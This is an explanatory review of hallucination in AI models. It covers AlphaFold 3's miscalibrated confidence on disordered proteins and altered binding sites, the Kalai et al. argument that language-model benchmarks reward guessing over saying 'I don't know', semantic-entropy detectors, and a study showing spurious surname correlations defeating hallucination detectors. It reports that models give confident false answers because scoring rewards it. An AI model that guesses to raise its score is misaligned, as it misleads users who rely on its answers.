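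A separate part of the network, the confidence head, produces these scores. During training, the model generates a complete structure in fewer, larger steps than usual, and the software measures its errors against the experimental structure. The confidence head learns to predict those errors from the network's internal description of the molecule, so it can learn only from cases where an experimental structure exists. A disordered region has no true coordinates to measure errors against, so a low score there is itself a generalisation from ordered proteins.

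Abramson and colleagues found the confidence scores well calibrated on recent additions to the PDB, which they did not filter for similarity to the training set. The structures of all those molecules had been determined experimentally, so good calibration on them does not guarantee good calibration on other molecules, such as proteins with no fixed structure. The confidence head also uses the same internal description that produced the structure. If that description barely changes when the protein changes, the confidence scores can't change much either.

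### How often disordered regions receive a false structure

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, tested AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally confirmed disorder. Each protein was more than 75% disordered. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT confidence score was above 70 and as disordered if it was below, and found that 32% of residues disagreed with DisProt. They classed 22% of all residues as hallucinations. The other 10% were disordered residues with high scores that are known to become structured in some circumstances.

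The 22% combines disordered residues that had high confidence with ordered residues that had low confidence. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, incorrectly presents it as the share of disordered residues for which the model predicts an ordered structure. Disordered residues with a confident structure would make up only about 10% of residues if nearly all of the 22% were ordered residues with low confidence, and 32% if all of it were disordered residues with high confidence. The study that reported the 22% also never examined the predicted shapes, so a false helix with a pLDDT of 60 would count as a correct prediction of disorder.

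Some of the confident structures may also be right under other conditions, since many disordered proteins fold when they bind to a partner. *DisProt in 2024* notes that AlphaFold 2 often gave confident structures to such proteins, perhaps because it had learned the folded form from similar complexes in the PDB. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* found confident scores for only 14.3% of about 3.5 million human residues that another program predicted to be disordered.

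AlphaFold 3 may likewise predict the structure a protein has with a partner when the partner is absent. When Gopalan and Narayanan added the usual partners of 17 proteins, the classification stayed the same for 89% of residues. Abramson and colleagues give a clearer example. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closed when a drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. A biologist who wants the structure of cereblon alone therefore gets a real structure, but one that cereblon has only when bound to a drug.

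A larger blind test was more favourable to AlphaFold 3. Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, compared dozens of programs on proteins whose disorder was not yet public when developers built the programs. On one set of 319 proteins, predicting disorder from how exposed each residue was in AlphaFold 3's structure gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.955 for the best specialised program. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT did worse, ranking 13th, two places below AlphaFold 2's. AlphaFold 3 often had higher confidence in regions where AlphaFold 2 had been unsure. This suggests that AlphaFold 3's structure is a better guide to disorder than its confidence score, which is plausible because the developers trained the model to draw disordered regions as exposed loops.

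### Low confidence on invented proteins

AlphaFold 2 can predict an unrealistic structure with high confidence. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) took a repetitive human protein, shuffled its repeating unit at random and gave the resulting artificial sequence to AlphaFold 2. It predicted a regular coil called a β-solenoid with an average confidence score (pLDDT) of 90.3, although the coil's core contained a stack of negatively charged residues, which would repel each other.

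They then made 78 sequences, each a random unit of 5 to 30 residues repeated ten times:

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β-solenoids predicted | 32 | 44 |
| Average pLDDT | 76.7 | 60.9 |
| β-solenoids with pLDDT above 80 | 16 | 2 |

AlphaFold 3 predicted more of the doubtful β-solenoids than AlphaFold 2 did, but nearly always with lower confidence. Nobody made these proteins in a laboratory, so a few may really form β-solenoids. However, a program that checks whether residues suit their surroundings gave poor scores to 20 of the 32 β-solenoids that AlphaFold 2 predicted.

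A user would have to choose the pLDDT threshold carefully. *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), describes hallucinations as quite rare and usually marked by a pLDDT well below 50. An average pLDDT of 60.9 would pass a threshold of 50 but fail the common one of 70.

Running the model again is a weaker safeguard. Gopalan and Narayanan made 15 predictions for each protein, using three random seeds, and the scores hardly varied. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* reports that the predicted structures were also identical across runs, whether they were right or wrong. It concludes that the model is reliable at predicting disorder in single proteins but unpredictable for complexes of several proteins.

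### Binding sites that should no longer bind

The confidence score failed more seriously in tests on proteins that do have a stable shape. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the places where small molecules bind. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position. The researchers then replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP, in three ways:

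- with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes most of the attraction
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket
- with residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3 and three similar models kept ATP in or near the original pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. Masters and colleagues simulated the physical forces to check that ATP should have left. It was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% with glycine, and never with either of the other two replacements. The tests with those two replacements are therefore strong evidence against the models, but the glycine test is weak evidence because ATP might well have stayed.

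The models could have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in the training data, but three of the four behaved the same way with MEK1, which was not. The researchers then altered the binding sites in 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its original position in 78% of cases before the changes and in 42% to 52% afterwards. A user who trusted only high-confidence predictions would still have accepted many that placed the molecule in a destroyed site.

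Masters and colleagues suggest an explanation. Changing 11 residues out of several hundred hardly affects the database search, so the model probably receives almost the same alignment as before. It has learned that proteins with these relatives hold ATP in this place, which was true throughout its training data. The model must also put the molecule somewhere, just as the image classifier had to choose a label for the dog. Only the confidence score could indicate that the molecule does not bind.

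Changes to the small molecule had more effect. When the researchers blocked the groups that let glucose bind, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket, as the simulations predicted. When they replaced ATP's negative charge with a positive one, the model moved the molecule only partly, and only at the highest charge they tested. The model has evidently learned something about these forces, but often not enough to override the position familiar from its training data.

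These inputs are deliberately unnatural, but the same preference affects predictions for real drugs. Zovegalisib binds to a hidden pocket in the protein PI3Kα, away from the site where ATP binds. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports that every model tested, under every setting tried, put the drug in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from its true position.

### Confidence and familiarity

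Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues throughout each of 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. Its ranking score, an overall confidence score that users commonly trust above 0.6, averaged 0.73 with 5% replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and fell into the low range only at 40%.

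No one determined the true structures of the altered proteins, and some may have kept their original structure after the smaller changes. It is much less likely that most would keep it with 40% of their residues replaced by ones chosen to disrupt it. ESMFold, a model that does not use alignments, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements. This is consistent with the idea that the alignment masks the effect of the changes on AlphaFold 3's predictions, although the two models were also trained differently.

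Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 assigned higher confidence to a single-chain protein if the training data contained a similar structure. The correlation was 0.39, so similarity accounts for about 15% of the variation in confidence. Higher confidence is reasonable for familiar structures, because predictions for them are probably more accurate. It becomes a fault when a protein resembles a familiar structure in the alignment but no longer folds that way.

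On 100 unaltered proteins with known structures, the scores correlated moderately with accuracy, at 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes. They were a poor guide for choosing among five predictions for the same protein. The highest-scoring prediction was the most accurate about 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong choice reduced accuracy only slightly on average, because the five predictions were usually similar.

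AlphaFold tends to predict familiar structures for natural fold-switching proteins, which can adopt two different stable structures. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold succeeded on only one of seven such targets outside its training set. AlphaFold 2 also predicted structures that contradicted strong evolutionary evidence in its input, which suggests that it was reproducing a memorised structure instead of inferring one from the input.

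### Can science manage hallucination?

Rathkopf argues that scientists can rely on a model that hallucinates if they can manage its errors. He calls the dangerous errors corrosive. These errors would change what scientists conclude, are not deliberate simplifications, and occur where nobody can anticipate them. An error that comes with a reliable warning is not corrosive, because a scientist can disregard it. His main example is AlphaFold 3, which he considers trustworthy because physical theory guided its training and confidence scores screen its output.

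The first reason is partly mistaken. Rathkopf writes that training penalised overlapping atoms and impossible bonds. This was true of AlphaFold 2, but Abramson and colleagues removed the penalties from AlphaFold 3 because diffusion produced realistic local structure without them. AlphaFold 3 instead penalises overlaps and some other errors when it ranks finished predictions. In one benchmark, 4.4% of predictions still had a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. Theory does influence the model through the PDB, since scientists use physics and chemistry to work out the structures in it, but the PDB contains few examples of what happens when a protein stops working.

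Rathkopf's second reason requires only that the score follow real accuracy across a wide range of cases, not that it be infallible, and the evidence mostly supports this for natural single proteins. Screening can catch hallucinations such as AlphaFold 3's β-solenoids. Rathkopf also describes pLDDT as a measure of agreement among several predictions, with idiosyncratic errors cancelling out, although he correctly says in a footnote that the network learns it from experimental structures. The difference matters because repeated runs tend to agree even when they are wrong.

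The altered binding sites are a much harder case for Rathkopf, because high confidence did not reliably separate the positions that were still possible from those that were not. Researchers now know that AlphaFold 3 responds too little to mutations, and can avoid using it to predict their effects. This arguably makes the errors less corrosive by his definition, since they are no longer unexpected. But Masters and colleagues looked for a way to predict for which complexes the predictions would fail, and found none. Neither the protein's family, the number of training examples nor the size and polarity of the small molecule made a clear difference.

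His other example, the weather model GenCast, has a similar weakness. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about research led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, reports that a year of GenCast's forecasts contained a systematic, noise-like error at the mesoscale, the scale of features such as thunderstorm systems.

Rathkopf's broader claim, that people should judge the whole scientific workflow and not only the model, holds up better against the tests. Masters and colleagues recommend counting overlapping atoms first, then running physical simulations or experiments before relying on a prediction for uses such as drug design. They used simulations to reject ATP positions that the models had predicted. A workflow with such a step could be dependable even if the confidence score is not, but a laboratory that skips the simulation to save time loses that protection.

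## Language models asked for facts that follow no pattern

When a protein has a stable shape, its sequence largely determines that shape, so a model can learn to infer the shape from the sequence. But a person's name, job and home town reveal almost nothing about their birthday, so a language model can reliably give the right date only if the date was in its training text. It can learn from other people's birthdays that the answer should be a day and a month. A model that follows this pattern will produce a plausible date even for someone who never appeared in the text.

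In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper traces such answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a developer fits the model to a very large body of text, usually by training it to predict each next word. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text contains none, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

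### Writing a statement and judging one

It is not obvious that a base model has to make errors, because a model that always responds "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites error-free training text. The proof therefore compares writing valid statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and E the set of plausible but false ones. Their sizes are |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p, and the proof assumes that p gives false statements zero probability. The model generates each statement x with probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the probability that a statement it generates is in E.

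The judging task, called Is-It-Valid, is half valid statements drawn from p and half false ones drawn evenly from E. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of statements it misjudges, then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold.

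Suppose the birthdays of 100 people appear equally often in the text, and a year has 365 days. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 false ones. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays, and for the other 20 people it spreads its probability evenly over all the dates. Each statement about those 20 gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects both the true and the false ones. The rejected true statements make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. Statements above the threshold have 80% of the probability in both the model and the text, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% minus about 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, since one in 365 of its guesses about those 20 people is right.

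The factor of 2 comes from the even split in the test. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The other misjudgements are valid statements below the threshold. If δ is small, the model places about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest is on false ones.

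### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if its δ is small, meaning that the model generates certain statements roughly as often as the text contains them. This differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A chatbot that declined every question could hardly be overconfident, but its δ would be large.

In the birthday example, a model could avoid all errors by mentioning only the 80 people whose dates it had learned. It would then give 100% of its probability to statements above the threshold, compared with 80% in the text. With a δ of 20%, the bound falls to zero.

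Pretraining discourages this solution. The usual loss is the average of −ln p̂(x) over texts from p, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a text that can occur under p. If δ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling the total to 1 would lower the loss. Training will tend to make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model, and less so after reinforcement learning, fits this account.

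### Facts that appear once

The example assumed that the model had not learned 20 of the birthdays. For real training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a question will be about someone the text never covered.

Suppose the text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. A hundred people have eight mentions each, and 200 people have one each. If we remove a mention at random, there is a 200 in 1,000 chance that it was the only one for that person, in which case the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next mention should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody new.

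That 20% is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Two thirds of the people in this example are singletons, but the rate is 20% because the denominator counts mentions rather than people. The model may remember every singleton perfectly. Its unavoidable errors are about people who are missing from the text, and the singletons only indicate how common such people are.

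For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. They then prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. The paper's summary, that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, leaves out these corrections. They matter for small collections. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is 90%, and the bound says nothing. The paper also proves that some calibrated method would do about as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the large example.

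The theorem fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. It does not explain why models invent book and article references, a well-known kind of hallucination. Authors and publishers mention most publications in several places, so the singleton rate for publications should be low. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so these extra errors don't contradict it, but they need another cause.

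### Rules the model cannot represent

The other cause that Kalai and colleagues analyse is a model that cannot represent the right rule, or represents it badly. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end with "his mind", but the trigram model receives only "out of" in both cases. If it continues with "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q about the woman and q about the man. These average one half for any q, and more training text would not change that.

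Newer models have had similar trouble with spelling. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. These models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so the letters are not directly available to them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. A better model or method can remove errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was not in the training text.

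### What the proof takes for granted

Several assumptions make the bound conservative. Real training text contains falsehoods, people phrase the same fact in many ways, and users ask questions that differ from those in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these to raise the error rate. The bound also assumes that facts are random and independent, but many personal details are partly predictable. A model may then repeat one wrong answer with confidence instead of giving varied guesses, as the next section describes.

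Critics have examined calibration most closely. The new theorem extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which did not cover prompts or abstention. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the earlier paper defined calibration by sorting statements into groups, so the strictness of the condition depends on how fine the groups are. The newer δ uses a single threshold, so it is a weaker condition and easier for a real model to meet. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. To remove this dependence, Kalai and Vempala also had to assume that the unseen facts have fairly regular probabilities.

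A more practical objection is that the bound depends on calibration, which post-training can destroy, and people use post-trained assistants. Kalai and colleagues agree, and argue that errors are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know".

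Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. Such examples record what the writers did not know, which has no particular connection with what the text leaves out. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

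### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

AI assistants still guess after their training is finished. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer. They attribute this to the way developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining for any p above zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would score about 10 points on average and make about 3,640 false statements. A model that said "I don't know" each time would make no false statements but would score zero.

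Nine of the ten widely used tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A search engine can supply missing facts, but when the search finds nothing, a model still scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining.

Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. OpenAI's older o4-mini had higher accuracy, with 20.6% right, but it got 76.8% wrong and declined only 2.6%.

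The arithmetic of the incentive is beyond dispute, but how strongly it shapes models is less certain, because nobody in these experiments has trained the same model under both kinds of grading. Evaluations encourage guessing because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

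### A penalty that depends on confidence

A test can make guessing unprofitable by taking away L points for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·L

and abstaining still scores zero. Answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make this break-even point equal to a chosen confidence t, the examiner solves t = L/(1 + L) for L, which gives

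L = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough to make guessing score worse on average than not answering. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −56.2, reversing their order.

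Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, as in India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the mainstream tests of language models and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then decide whether to guess or abstain based on the size of the penalty. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit, it declined 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instructions. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred than before but got only about 6 more right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

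Stating a penalty does not ensure that a model can estimate its chance of being right. In a test of four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. Tests without a stated penalty are therefore closer to ordinary use.

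### Semantic entropy

One way to find out which answers are guesses relies on the fact that guesses vary. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. "7 March" and "the seventh of March" form one group. "In March" stays outside it, because it does not imply the seventh.
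3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute the entropy, H = −(p₁·ln p₁ + p₂·ln p₂ + …).

If ten answers split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, the entropy is −(0.4·ln 0.4 + 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.3·ln 0.3), or 1.09 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. Without the grouping, ten phrasings of one date would count as ten different answers.

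The method suits birthdays. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over the year, ten samples will all differ about 88% of the time, which gives the maximum entropy of 2.30. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that answers without enough knowledge behind them tend to be arbitrary, and so to contradict one another from sample to sample. Researchers in this field call them confabulations. (Confusingly, Kim and colleagues use that word for the opposite kind, errors that recur however someone phrases the question.)

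If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the entropy of its answers is zero, just as it would be if the date were right. This can happen if the training text repeats a mistake, or if a misleading pattern points to one answer. Ensembles of networks have the same weakness, because the networks can all agree on a wrong answer.

### Tests of agreement between answers

In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy could detect confabulations, including on unseen questions, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). SelfCheckGPT had applied the same idea in 2023 by checking for sentences that other samples of the model's output contradict. Both methods multiply the computation needed for an answer by the number of samples. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to estimate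 semantic entropy with less computation.

Later researchers adapted the method to single claims within a longer text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that takes 25 samples and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. This gives at most three groups, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.10.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often the method fails completely, which happens when all of a model's sampled answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Among questions on which a model hallucinated, this share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Token probabilities still helped in many of these cases. On six of seven datasets, the model was typically less certain of its tokens when the unanimous answer was wrong. But between 21% and 56% of the unanimous hallucinations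 had lower token uncertainty than the median unanimous answer without a hallucination. A detector that used both measures would still miss many errors that a model makes consistently and confidently.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows the percentages without and with the check. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

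| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined a third of the questions, which may have included many where its answers would have varied. Most of the remaining errors were answers the model gave twice. The check also removed some correct answers from every model, so it would lower a score based on accuracy alone. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, the model used the second step to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

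These figures come from default settings and deliberately narrow questions, so they do not rank the models in general or give their error rates in everyday use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, says the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of questions from Google. The remaining 29.8% includes both errors and abstentions. On questions in 12 languages about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one language, 12.1% of the model's answers were wrong, the lowest rate among the models compared.

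Anthropic reports that hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. Users flag conversations in which something seems to have gone wrong, so a hallucination rate for these cases is not comparable with a rate for a fixed set of questions.

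Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions that the models have to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If that score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as Anthropic's net score did earlier in the year, the additional answers were right only about half the time. Mythos 5.1 would score higher on accuracy, but the older model's abstentions would better serve anyone for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

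## Language models that infer a person's details from a surname

A name can be a good clue to a person's birthplace, though it reveals almost nothing about their birthday. Many people whose surnames end in "-kov" come from Russia, and a language model can learn this from its training text. If someone asks where a stranger called Volkov was born, the model may name the same Russian city every time. Semantic entropy detects a guess only when the model's answers vary, so it would miss this one.

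*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines how such patterns affect hallucination detectors. The link between surname and birthplace is a spurious correlation, since it is real in the training text but doesn't determine where a particular person was born. Nobody can adjust the strength of this link in ordinary text, so the researchers invented a population in which they could control it.

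### Twenty thousand invented people

Each of the 20,000 people had a first name, middle name and surname, plus six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. Templates turned these profiles into sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell is born in Camden, NJ."

The researchers set the strength of the correlation with a probability, ρ. They assigned each surname one value of an attribute, such as a city. A person with that surname received this value with probability ρ, and otherwise a value picked at random from all the possible ones, so at ρ = 0 the surname would not help predict the attribute. With 200 cities and ρ = 0.9, a person would have the surname's city with probability 0.9 + 0.1/200, or just over 90%, because the random draw sometimes picks the same city.

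The first 10,000 people appeared in the pretraining text, each in 50 differently worded descriptions. The models, which had the same basic design as OpenAI's early model GPT-2, then trained on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000 people. The researchers kept the other 10,000 people for tests. The pretraining text contained no false statements and repeated its facts many times, so neither bad sources nor facts that appear only once can explain the models' errors.

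To test hallucination detectors, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and changed their middle names, which turned them into strangers. They then asked the models for birthplaces under both the original and the altered names. Every answer about a stranger counted as a hallucination, and a detector had to separate these answers from the ones about known people. The detectors used:

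- perplexity, which is exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ) for an answer of N tokens with probabilities pᵢ, and equals 1 if the model is certain of every token
- the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token, either overall or within a short sliding window
- an attention score, which comes from the way the model passes information between tokens
- linear probes on the model's internal activations.

### How the difference disappears

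Some of these detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC dropped sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most could no longer separate the two groups reliably. Their accuracy also fell, as did the share of hallucinations they caught at a 5% false alarm rate. The models' answers about strangers matched the surname's assigned value more often as ρ rose.

A calculation with 200 cities shows why the task becomes harder. Suppose a model has memorised everyone in its training text, and its confidence about strangers exactly matches how reliable surnames are. If each city is a single token, the detectors have these numbers to work with:

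| | Known person | Stranger, ρ = 0 | Stranger, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 100% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Perplexity of that answer | 1 | 200 | 1.11 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0 | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| Chance that ten sampled answers agree | 100% | almost 0 | 35% |

This ideal model is still 10 points less confident about strangers at ρ = 0.9, so a threshold of 95% would separate the groups perfectly. But a real model's confidence in facts it has learned varies. A variation of 10 points would mix the two groups at ρ = 0.9, though not at ρ = 0.

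The wording of the answers does not distinguish knowledge from hallucination either. At ρ = 0.9, about nine in ten known people were born in the city associated with their surname. Changing a known person's middle name produces a stranger, and that city is also the best guess for the stranger's birthplace. The model then gives the same answer to both questions, but the researchers count one as knowledge and the other as a hallucination.

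The probes also failed, even though a model's activations can contain information that never affects its answer. This is possibly because a model that has learned the surname rule can reduce its loss relatively little further by recognising whole names. In the example with 200 cities, the rule alone lowers the average loss from 5.30 nats to 0.85, which is 84% of the improvement available from memorising every person, and it requires only one fact per surname. As with the two water gauges, the full name and the surname usually lead to the same answer in training, so a low loss does not show which one the model relies on.

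These models were small and had been trained only on data about the invented people, so the researchers repeated the test with SmolLM2, an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They continued its training on a mixture of web pages and the invented profiles, which another model had rewritten in more natural language. The detectors got worse in the same way at high ρ.

The phrasing of a question can also be a misleading clue. In a further experiment, the researchers linked one attribute, such as profession, to a fixed way of phrasing the question. Without this link, perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1. As the link became stronger, perplexity failed badly and most of the other detectors got worse.

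### Training models to decline

Developers can teach a model to abstain by adding training questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". Wang and colleagues did this with questions about people absent from the pretraining text. They gave these people the same mix of names as the people in that text, so that a model could not learn to abstain just because a name looked unusual.

They then tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known people and 5,000 new strangers. As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions correctly about the known people and declined fewer questions about the strangers. In a more detailed test of a medium-sized model, nearly all the lost accuracy came from declining questions it could have answered, and it rarely gave a wrong answer about a person it knew. It also answered questions about strangers that it should have declined. Both errors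 would be expected if the model could no longer tell the two groups apart.

Training a model to decline questions about some attributes of unknown people also did not make it decline questions about the other attributes. This suggests that the model learned to refuse particular kinds of question rather than to detect unknown people in general.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues describe these hallucinations as "immune to model scaling", which is a strong conclusion to draw from small models spanning a tenfold range of sizes. There were only 60,000 facts to learn, and if the smallest model could already store most of them, extra capacity would have made little difference. Still, there is reason to expect the problem to persist in bigger models, because a surname is just as informative about a stranger however many facts a model can store.

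### A model that memorises and generalises

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about confidence, using a much simpler model than a language model. Each person is a point x on a sphere, and the answer y is either +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, the correlated region, the position of x predicts y with 99% accuracy. The average answer there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on the positive side and −0.98 on the negative side. Elsewhere, in the noisy region, y is a coin toss with an average of 0. (The paper uses ρ here for the share of the sphere that the correlated region occupies, not for the strength of the correlation.)

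The model's output is f(x), and its size |f(x)| serves as the model's confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ. To find f, the model uses kernel regression, which predicts an answer from those of similar training examples. It minimises

(1/N)·Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ·‖f‖²

where N is the number of examples. The second term penalises complicated functions, and λ determines how heavily. With enough data, |f(x)| approaches these values:

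| | Known, correlated region | Known, noisy region | New, correlated region | New, noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual facts (λ > 0) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Only memorises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
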